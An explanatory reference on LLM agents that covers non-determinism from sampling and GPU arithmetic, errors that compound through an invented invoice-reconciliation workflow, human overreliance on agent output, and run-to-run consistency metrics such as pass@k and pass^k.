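# Non-determinism, compounding errors and overreliance in LLM agents

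## How an LLM agent works and what can go wrong in a chain of steps

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to choose actions one at a time, giving it the result of each action before it chooses the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search the web and process invoices.

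An agent given the same task twice can act differently each time, which engineers call non-determinism. A mistake at one step can cause mistakes in later steps. People or other programs sometimes accept an agent's output without checking it enough. These problems have different causes and remedies, but discussions of agents often treat them as one. Telling them apart requires a basic understanding of what happens during a run.

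### Tokens, context and probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number, so the model receives text as a list of integers. Common English words mostly take one token each, but other languages often need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

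The context is the full list of tokens the model receives for one prediction. It usually holds more than the user typed. A chat product silently adds a system prompt (a block of standing instructions) before the user's words. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude is thousands of tokens long. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through the layers of a neural network, whose internal values were fixed during training. The network then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

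Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". In their example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model also gives every other token a small probability. The network outputs only these probabilities, so a separate step has to pick one token. One method draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 gives "all", a number from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", and so on. Another method always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature controls how often a less probable token is chosen.

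Suppose the first draw gives "all". The program adds it to the end of the context, which now reads "So long and thanks for all", and runs the model again. This time "the" gets a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. If the first draw had given "your" instead of "all", the second prediction would have started from a different context and produced a different list. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a special token that ends the response.

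So even within a single answer, the model's earlier output is part of its later input. An agent extends this from words to actions.

### The agent loop

An agent's model still only outputs tokens, but some of those tokens can form a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as search for a phrase, run a command or look up a record. The model cannot carry out the request itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

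The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and determines when to stop. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, while some product makers call everything except the model a harness. Below, "scaffold" means everything around the model.

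Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Take a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. One round goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts such as the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The model outputs a tool call, in this case a command that prints the README.
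3. The scaffold runs the command and captures the result.
4. The scaffold appends the tool call and its result to the old context and sends the whole thing back to the model.

The rounds continue until the model outputs an ordinary message instead of a tool call. Many scaffolds also set a maximum number of rounds, according to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*.

In step 4, the new context begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin's reason for this is that the server can reuse computation it has already done. But it also means that whatever the model output in round 1, whether a sensible plan or a misread number, is part of its input in every later round.

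Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, put this in symbols. At step $k$ the model receives a context $C_k$ and generates a response $G_k$, and the environment returns a result $R_k$. With $\oplus$ for joining pieces of text end to end, the next context is

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k$$

and the trajectory, the full record of a run of $K$ steps, is the last context with the last response and result joined on:

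$$\tau = C_K \oplus G_K \oplus R_K.$$

Nothing is missing from it, because $C_K$ already holds the starting instructions and every earlier response and result.

These formulas hold for scaffolds that only append. Long runs can break this pattern because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens that one call can handle. To stay within the window, Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a set threshold, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Later steps then receive an early detail, right or wrong, only in whatever form the compacted version preserves.

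The loop also lets an agent recover from a failed step. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run in which an agent is asked which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was originally made for. Its first search shows that the program is a media center named Front Row. A search for "Front Row" then fails but returns a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". The agent searches for that title and finds the answer, the keyboard's function keys. It had the right search term only because the previous search had failed and the scaffold had added the list of similar titles to the context. The scaffold would have added a misleading search result in the same way.

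That run uses the ReAct design, in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Other scaffolds do more between actions. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one called Triframe, in which one model call proposes a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then runs only the highest-rated action. Because the same model can behave differently in two scaffolds, Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold.

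### An invoice in twenty steps

In an invented example, a company keeps its books in euros and buys from suppliers abroad. An agent reconciles each supplier's invoice with the company's records and prepares the payment, and a bookkeeper approves the result. Software of this type is on sale. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the supplier against the company's list and drafts a purchase invoice. A person must approve the draft before anything goes into the accounts.

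In the invented company, a typical run takes twenty steps.

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Read the invoice | 1. Open the PDF. 2. Read the supplier's name and tax number. 3. Read the date and total. 4. Read the line items. |
| Find the order | 5. Find the supplier in the company's list. 6. List its open purchase orders. 7. Pick the order that the invoice belongs to. 8. Open the receiving report for that order. |
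| Convert the currency | 9. Identify the currency. 10. Look up the exchange rate for the invoice date. 11. Convert the invoice's amounts. 12. Convert the order's amounts. |
| Match the amounts | 13. Compare quantities with the receiving report. 14. Compare prices with the order. 15. Compare the totals. 16. Record any difference. |
| Post the payment | 17. Choose the ledger account. 18. Draft the payment. 19. Send the draft to the bookkeeper. 20. Post the payment after approval. |

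The matching stage follows a standard accounting procedure. Averkamp's *What is the three-way match?* describes how a company compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order, which shows what it agreed to buy, and the receiving report, which shows what arrived. This keeps the company from paying an incorrect or fraudulent invoice.

Each step after the first depends on something an earlier step produced. If the agent picks the wrong order at step 7, it opens the wrong receiving report at step 8 and compares the invoice with the wrong papers at steps 13 to 15, though it may make no mistakes in the comparison itself.

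Engineers could write this sequence into code and call the model only for individual jobs such as reading the PDF. Anthropic calls such a system a workflow, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process itself. It advises using workflows for well-defined tasks and agents where nobody can predict the number of steps. Invoices fall in between, because most are routine but now and then one covers two orders, or half a delivery, and needs steps that nobody listed. In this example the model chooses the steps, so the table shows a usual run, not a fixed script. A script would fix the order of the steps, but a bad result could still pass from one step to the next. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that workflows have error cascades too.

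### Variation, error and reliance

The invoice agent can illustrate variation, error and reliance, which the rest of this reference covers in that order. In this example, a Canadian dollar is worth €0.65 and a US dollar is worth €0.90.

A supplier sends an invoice for 10,000 Canadian dollars, and the company runs the agent on it twice in a test system. In one run the agent follows the table. In the other it identifies the currency and looks up the exchange rate right after reading the invoice, before it searches for the order. The trajectories are the same through step 4, but few lines match after that. Both runs post €6,500 to the same supplier, because the rate depends on the invoice date and not on when the agent looks it up. The variation may frustrate whoever has to debug the agent, but it isn't an error, because the payment is right both times.

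Another Canadian supplier also bills 10,000 Canadian dollars, but its invoice shows only a "$" sign. At step 9 of every run, the agent treats the sign as US dollars, so the payment comes out at €9,000, which is €2,500 too much. The matching stage does not catch this because the purchase order shows the same bare "$" and the agent converts both documents at the same wrong rate. Someone who ran the agent ten times and compared the answers would see ten identical payments and might well conclude that it was reliable. Because the error is the same in every run, finding it requires information from outside the run, such as the currency in the supplier's contract.

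Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish "stochasticity", an agent's tendency to respond differently under identical conditions, from a "spiky" capability profile. A model with a spiky profile is consistently strong at some kinds of task and consistently weak at others that look no harder to a person.

Reliance concerns what happens after the agent has finished its part. Suppose that in one run the matching goes well, but at step 18 the agent misplaces a decimal point and drafts a payment of €65,000 instead of €6,500. The bookkeeper, who has approved several hundred correct drafts since the spring, approves this one without opening it. The agent made the error, but the loss also required the bookkeeper's approval, and a glance at the invoice would have prevented it. The bookkeeper would have approved a correct draft in the same way, and no money would have been lost. Microsoft warns users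 of its product that supplier matches and account classifications can be inaccurate, and tells them to review every draft. Software can require a click before it posts a payment, but the click is poor evidence that anyone read the draft.

Another agent may also be the one that accepts the output. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". Three other agents act on this number without checking the chart: a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses.

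Variation shows up when someone compares two runs, while finding an error takes only one run and the right answer. Reliance does not appear in the agent's trajectory, because it lies in what the bookkeeper, or the next agent, does with the result. Real cases mix all three. An agent that misreads the "$" sign in one run out of ten shows both variation and error, and whether the company loses money depends on whether anyone checks that draft. Making every run identical would not correct an agent that misreads the sign every time, and it would not stop the bookkeeper from approving drafts unread.

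## Why the same request can produce different output

A computation is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, so whether an LLM is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. For a user, the input is the prompt, but for the server running the model, it is all the requests being processed together, often from many users. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He explains that the server returns exactly the same numbers when given exactly the same set of requests. A user who repeats a prompt can still get different answers, because the output also depends on other people's requests, which the user can't control.

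Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write this as a formula. Slightly shortened, it is

$$y = F(x, s; M, D; B)$$

where $y$ is the output, $x$ the prompt, $s$ the seed of the random number generator, $M$ the model, $D$ the hardware and software it runs on, and $B$ the state of the batch, meaning the group of requests that the server happens to process together. Sending the same $x$ again guarantees the same $y$ only if everything else also stays the same or makes no difference. Someone who uses a model over the internet controls $x$ and not much more.

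### Sampling

The best-known cause of variation is the random draw between tokens, which engineers put there on purpose. Before the draw, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The server converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give in a form that includes the temperature $T$:

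$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the invoice agent has just read an invoice and only two tokens are plausible. One begins a search for the purchase order and has a logit of 2. The other begins an exchange rate lookup and has a logit of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of the order search | Probability of the rate lookup | Chance that two runs choose differently |
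|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

At temperature 0, the formula for token probabilities would divide by zero, so the server skips random sampling and picks the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures, a fixed seed can in principle make the draw repeatable, because a random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Providers don't guarantee repeatable output, however. The blogger zansara points out that OpenAI promises only a best effort and warns that changes to its systems can still alter the output.

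Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5, don't let users change the temperature. In an experiment from *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 requirements three times, with a success rate close to 96% each time. The number of valid test cases stayed the same for 33 of the requirements, though the test cases themselves could differ.

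### Arithmetic at temperature 0

Greedy decoding removes random sampling, but models on busy servers can still give different answers to the same prompt. This happens because computers round numbers when they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result.

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, does not fit. The result can therefore depend on which numbers the computer adds first. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case:

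$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to the huge number. On the right, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. A short program that added eight numbers in random orders produced 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

Language models usually run in formats with few digits, which makes the effect larger. BF16, a common one, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 as an example. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, because the sum rounds down, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, which takes twice the memory, both orders give the same result.

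This matters because the server does not always add in the same order. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a graphics processor (GPU) that has two cores and must compute $a + b + c + d$. If this is the only sum in the batch, the GPU splits it between the cores and adds their results, computing $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four such sums, both cores can stay busy without splitting any of them, so each core adds whole sums from left to right, as $((a+b)+c)+d$.

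A server puts more requests in each batch when it is busy. The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and that order affects the last digits of the logits. A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Most of the fast kernels in use are not batch-invariant.

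Servers cache what they computed for the earlier part of an agent's context and reuse it, as Bolin described for Codex. Xin and colleagues found that how much of a prompt is already cached can also change how the GPU groups the additions.

Usually this has no visible effect, because the most probable token is far ahead of the next one. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a point where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first setup and "have" in the second, and the model then continues two different texts.

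In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server under load, generating 512 tokens of output for each. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

For an agent, the token that changes may be part of a tool call. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) tested 188 queries that a model should answer with a function call, and for two of them the call itself changed with the batch. That is about 1% of the queries, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in a run.

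The same shifts affect output above temperature 0, where they slightly move the boundaries between tokens in the random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

### The explanation from random thread order

Another explanation was common before He's article and still circulates. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order. If each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition is random. Yuan and colleagues describe the problem this way, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their wording to disagree with it.

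The disagreement is about the forward pass, the computation that turns the context into probabilities for the next token. In one test, multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical bits every time, whereas the results should have varied if random thread order were the cause. Adding numbers in the order they arrive requires an operation called an atomic add, and a typical forward pass contains none. Programmers can usually avoid atomic adds with little loss of speed, either by giving each core a whole sum or by combining partial sums in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues agree that the kernels of the forward pass do not use them.

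This argument holds for most kernels but not all. Qi and colleagues ran a single prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 GPU at temperature 0 and still got different texts. The batch contained no other requests, so it could not have caused the variation. At the 280th token, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step BF16 allows for numbers of that size, and this reversed the ranking of two tokens. The variation stopped when they switched off the attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library. They did not establish what happens inside that kernel, so random thread order remains a possible cause.

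The dispute also doesn't undermine Yuan and colleagues' measurements. They deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware, which changes the order of addition regardless of what the threads do.

### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab tested the batch explanation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different 1,000-token completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

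All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so both are true. This near-tie separated only 8 completions from the rest, so most of the 80 versions must have come from later ones.

Replacing the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests are in the batch, made all 1,000 completions identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the change removed the suspected cause without altering the model or the prompt.

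The new kernels made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard server (vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models) produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds, compared with 55 seconds with the new kernels. A better attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard time.

### How much the results change

Atil and colleagues measured how much output varies in models served through commercial interfaces, where outsiders cannot inspect the batch. They ran five models ten times each at temperature 0, with a fixed seed, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On some sets, the accuracy of the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points.

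All ten runs in the study agreed on the answer much more often than on the wording. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but it wrote identical text for only 36.8%. Its answers were less stable on college mathematics, where it got 88% of the questions right in at least one run but only 44% right in every run.

The team could only guess why the hosted models' output varied. When it ran one of the open models on its own GPUs, without the usual speed optimizations, the output stopped varying, as the batch explanation predicts. These models date from 2024 and earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

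Yuan and colleagues varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes), for twelve combinations. In BF16 at temperature 0, a small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both standard deviations were zero. On a larger set of problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

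With greater precision, the order of addition still affects the result, but the differences are so small that they rarely change which of two tokens ranks higher. However, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. A version that stores the model in BF16 and computes in FP32 uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

The 9-point figure is probably near the upper end of what to expect. The competition set has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by more than 3 points, and reasoning models write very long answers that pass through many near-ties. Xin and colleagues tested one model on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, changing nothing else. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because wrong answers became right about as often as right ones became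 wrong.

Which of those numbers matters depends on how the output is used. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) defines two results as equivalent if they agree on every property that later steps use. For the invoice agent, those properties might be the supplier, the amount and the ledger account. By that standard, most of the 790 changes are harmless, but the 33 are not. The next section covers how much such differences change the success rates of agents at temperature 0.

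### Servers that give repeatable output

Within weeks of He's article, engineers built batch-invariant kernels into SGLang, another open-source server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the result. The server also makes sampling above temperature 0 repeatable by computing the random numbers from the user's seed, so the same input and seed always give the same token. vLLM has a similar mode.

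The drawback is that every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests on SGLang, only one of which needed repeatable output, the server's total throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the faster kernels but holds them back from the user. It then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, which fixes the order of addition. If a token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from the recomputed version. Requests that do not need repeatable output skip the check. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a variant that checks only the steps where the leading tokens have similar scores.

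Other systems keep the fast kernels and control the batch. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, 256 in their tests. This works well on a busy server but badly on a quiet one, where most of the entries are dummies. Qi and colleagues fix the batch's shape only for runs that someone wants to compare.

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually. The variation comes from the server switching between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, holds constant the few values that control the switching.

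| System | What it keeps fixed | Measured cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of addition in each kernel | 34% more time on average (LMSYS) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Order of addition in each kernel | 118–150% more time (Qi and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | Order of addition during the check | 2% fewer tokens per second when 1 request in 11 needs it (Gond and colleagues) |
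| CoRun | Size of the batch | 68% more time per token in one test batch (Zhao and colleagues) |
| BlockLock | Shape of the batch | 5–7% more time on average in vLLM (Qi and colleagues) |
| Detent | Choice of kernels | 4–17% more time per token (Xin and colleagues) |

Each team used its own models, hardware and loads, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as ordinary serving, though the worst cases came from servers whose queues kept growing. LLM-42 does well when few requests need repeatable output, but when every request needed it, Zhao's team and Xin's team each found LLM-42 much slower than their own system.

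The extra time needed to produce repeatable output has fallen quickly, from about 60% in September 2025 to less than 10% on some workloads by November 2026. The slowdown is becoming a weaker reason to do without repeatable output, at least for people who run their own servers. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to switch it on.

Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to the same hardware, software versions and number of GPUs working together. New kernels can also break batch invariance. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined kernels written by LLM agents and found that 19 of 83 released ones were not batch-invariant.

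### Changes outside the model

Every system in the table is designed to produce the same output for the same context. But an agent's context includes tool results, which no server can keep constant. If a tool returns something different today than it did yesterday, the model receives a different context from the next step on. Its output may then differ from yesterday's, even if the model always produces the same output for a given context.

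In the invented company, a colleague might close one of the supplier's open orders between two runs, so the list at step 6 is shorter the second time. If the exchange-rate service responds too slowly, the scaffold appends an error message instead of the rate. An agent that runs two searches at once may receive the results in either order. Web search results are especially unstable because pages and rankings change constantly.

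A provider may also update a model or the software around it without changing the name that customers use. OpenAI's interface returns a code called a system fingerprint, which, as zansara explains, lets users notice such changes. It does not let them go back to the old version.

Mandl and colleagues recommend recording the prompt, model version, sampling settings and tool configuration before each run. An engineer can then tell which of them changed between runs. To replay a run exactly, the engineer would also have to save every tool result and feed it back in at the same step.

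### Repeatable output can still be wrong

In the test with 1,319 mathematics problems, SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text at every level of load. It answered 93.63% of the problems correctly and got the same 84 wrong every time. Repeating the run would not have exposed these errors, just as it would not expose the invoice agent's misreading of the bare "$".

A batch-invariant server settles each near-tie using one fixed order of addition, and another fixed order may settle it the other way. Its repeatable output is therefore not a true answer that the variation had obscured. Xin and colleagues found that two configurations of their system, Detent, could produce different texts for the same problem, even though each configuration was repeatable.

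Rewording a request can also change the output. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, by da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues, treats this sensitivity to phrasing, or "prompt brittleness", as a threat to experiments alongside randomness. Batch invariance doesn't prevent it, because batch invariance applies only when $x$ stays the same, token for token. If one bookkeeper writes "Reconcile this invoice" and another writes "Please check this invoice against our orders", the model receives different inputs. It could give each bookkeeper the same answer every day and still give the two of them different answers.

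## How much an agent's results differ from run to run

When an agent picks a different token, the rest of its output changes, as a chatbot's would, but the scaffold may also run a different command, and the agent then continues with different information. If two words are almost equally likely, the choice between them can determine whether a run succeeds or fails.

### From one token to a different plan

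Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from two runs of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

The first run then searched inside one file, whose location the model had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. The commands returned different results, so the next step began from a different context in each run. The first run found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The second run explored more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

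This shows how a small difference can spread, but it doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the outcome. Both runs found the right file, and the first could still have put the method in the right place. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a more direct test with agents that play a doctor. The experimenters took finished runs, removed the final diagnosis, and had the model make it ten more times from the same history. For the three main models, 17–34% of the histories produced a real mix of right and wrong diagnoses, so the outcome of those runs was still open at the last step. The test used only cases that the agent sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the share across all cases would be lower.

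Most runs start to differ early, even if the difference that matters comes later. Bjarnason's team studied DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, and found that the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Even token 56 is within the first 1% of the trajectory.

An agent's final results can differ greatly from run to run. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent three times on the same task. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, which changed different numbers of files.

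### Measuring consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish outcome consistency from trajectory consistency. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. If $p$ is the share of runs that solve a task, the score for that task is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. A bad agent can therefore be very consistent. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, lists an agent that solves only 16.7% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, so scores from the first preprint are not comparable.

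Trajectory consistency measures whether the runs take similar actions. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of the actions. If the invoice agent looks up the exchange rate before the purchase order in one run and after it in another, the runs differ only in order.

Two other measures describe repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. When $k=1$, both equal the average success rate, pass@1. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents, which have to give every customer the right answer. Agents using GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

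Suppose agent A always solves 75% of its tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves every task 75% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 75% | 75% |
| pass@4 | 75% | 99.6% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 32% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.25 |

For agent B, pass^4 is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$, and pass@4 is $1 - 0.25^4 \approx 0.996$. B is better for someone who can recognize a correct result, because four attempts almost always include one. A company that runs its agent once per invoice gets the same number of errors from either agent. But A fails on the same kinds of invoice every time, so the bookkeeper can learn to process those by hand.

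Testers have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. If an agent solves a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

and the figures for a whole benchmark are averages over its tasks. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With 7 successes in 10 runs and $k=5$, that is 21 groups out of 252, or 8.3%. Simply computing $0.7^5$ would give 16.8%, and this shortcut is too high on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the sampling variance of both estimates, which indicates how far to trust them when there are few runs.

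Among real models, Claude Opus 5 is more like agent A, and GPT-5.4 is more like agent B. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs per task on simulated business workflows. The two models had nearly the same pass@1, 66.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.4% for GPT-5.4. However, Claude Opus 5 solved 241 tasks in all 20 runs and failed 106 in all 20, while GPT-5.4 solved 128 every time and failed 45 every time.

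### 60,000 runs of a coding benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues published a large study of this variation in February 2026. It uses SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a software project, and automated tests check the fix. The team tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, at temperature 0 and at its recommended temperature. The team ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

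Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, for example, scored between 18.2% and 21.4%. The standard deviation was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, and in several cases it was higher. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the spread.

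Most papers report a single run per task. If a new agent scores 33% and the old one 31%, the difference may be luck. The number of runs $n$ that each agent needs for a fair comparison is roughly

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and the two $z$ values set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed difference. For the usual choices (5% and 20%), they add up to about 2.8. With the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

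An agent's benchmark score can vary by only a few points between runs while its results on individual tasks vary much more, because the score is an average over many tasks and gains on some cancel losses on others. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in unfamiliar codebases, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of any model, varying by only 0.4 points. But it was also the least consistent model on individual tasks, where its score had an average standard deviation of 16.9 points.

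Pass@5 and pass^5 give more information about individual tasks than pass@1 does. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Both agents fall between the extremes of agents A and B. If DeepSWE-preview had solved every task with the same 34.4% probability, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. So it solved some tasks fairly reliably and others hardly ever.

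The team concludes from this contrast that better models are more consistent. But the scaffolds also differ, and the same model can be fairly steady in one and much less so in another. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved only 35.4% of the tasks on average, and five attempts added 24.9 points, the largest gain in the study.

### Consistency and confidence in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They presented the results at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Each model attempted every task from two benchmarks five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. From the other, τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline service tasks, leaving out 24 in which earlier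 researchers had found errors.

Outcome consistency remained low across the models. Agents were better at repeating the mix of actions than their order, and this was true of all 15 agents on Princeton's tracker. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score, which also covers resistance to faults and rewording, rose only a little. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

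The study also asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was in its result. This matters because an agent that knows when it has probably failed can ask for help. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the results it gives 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, the team sorted results into $B$ groups by confidence and computed

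$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\rvert$$

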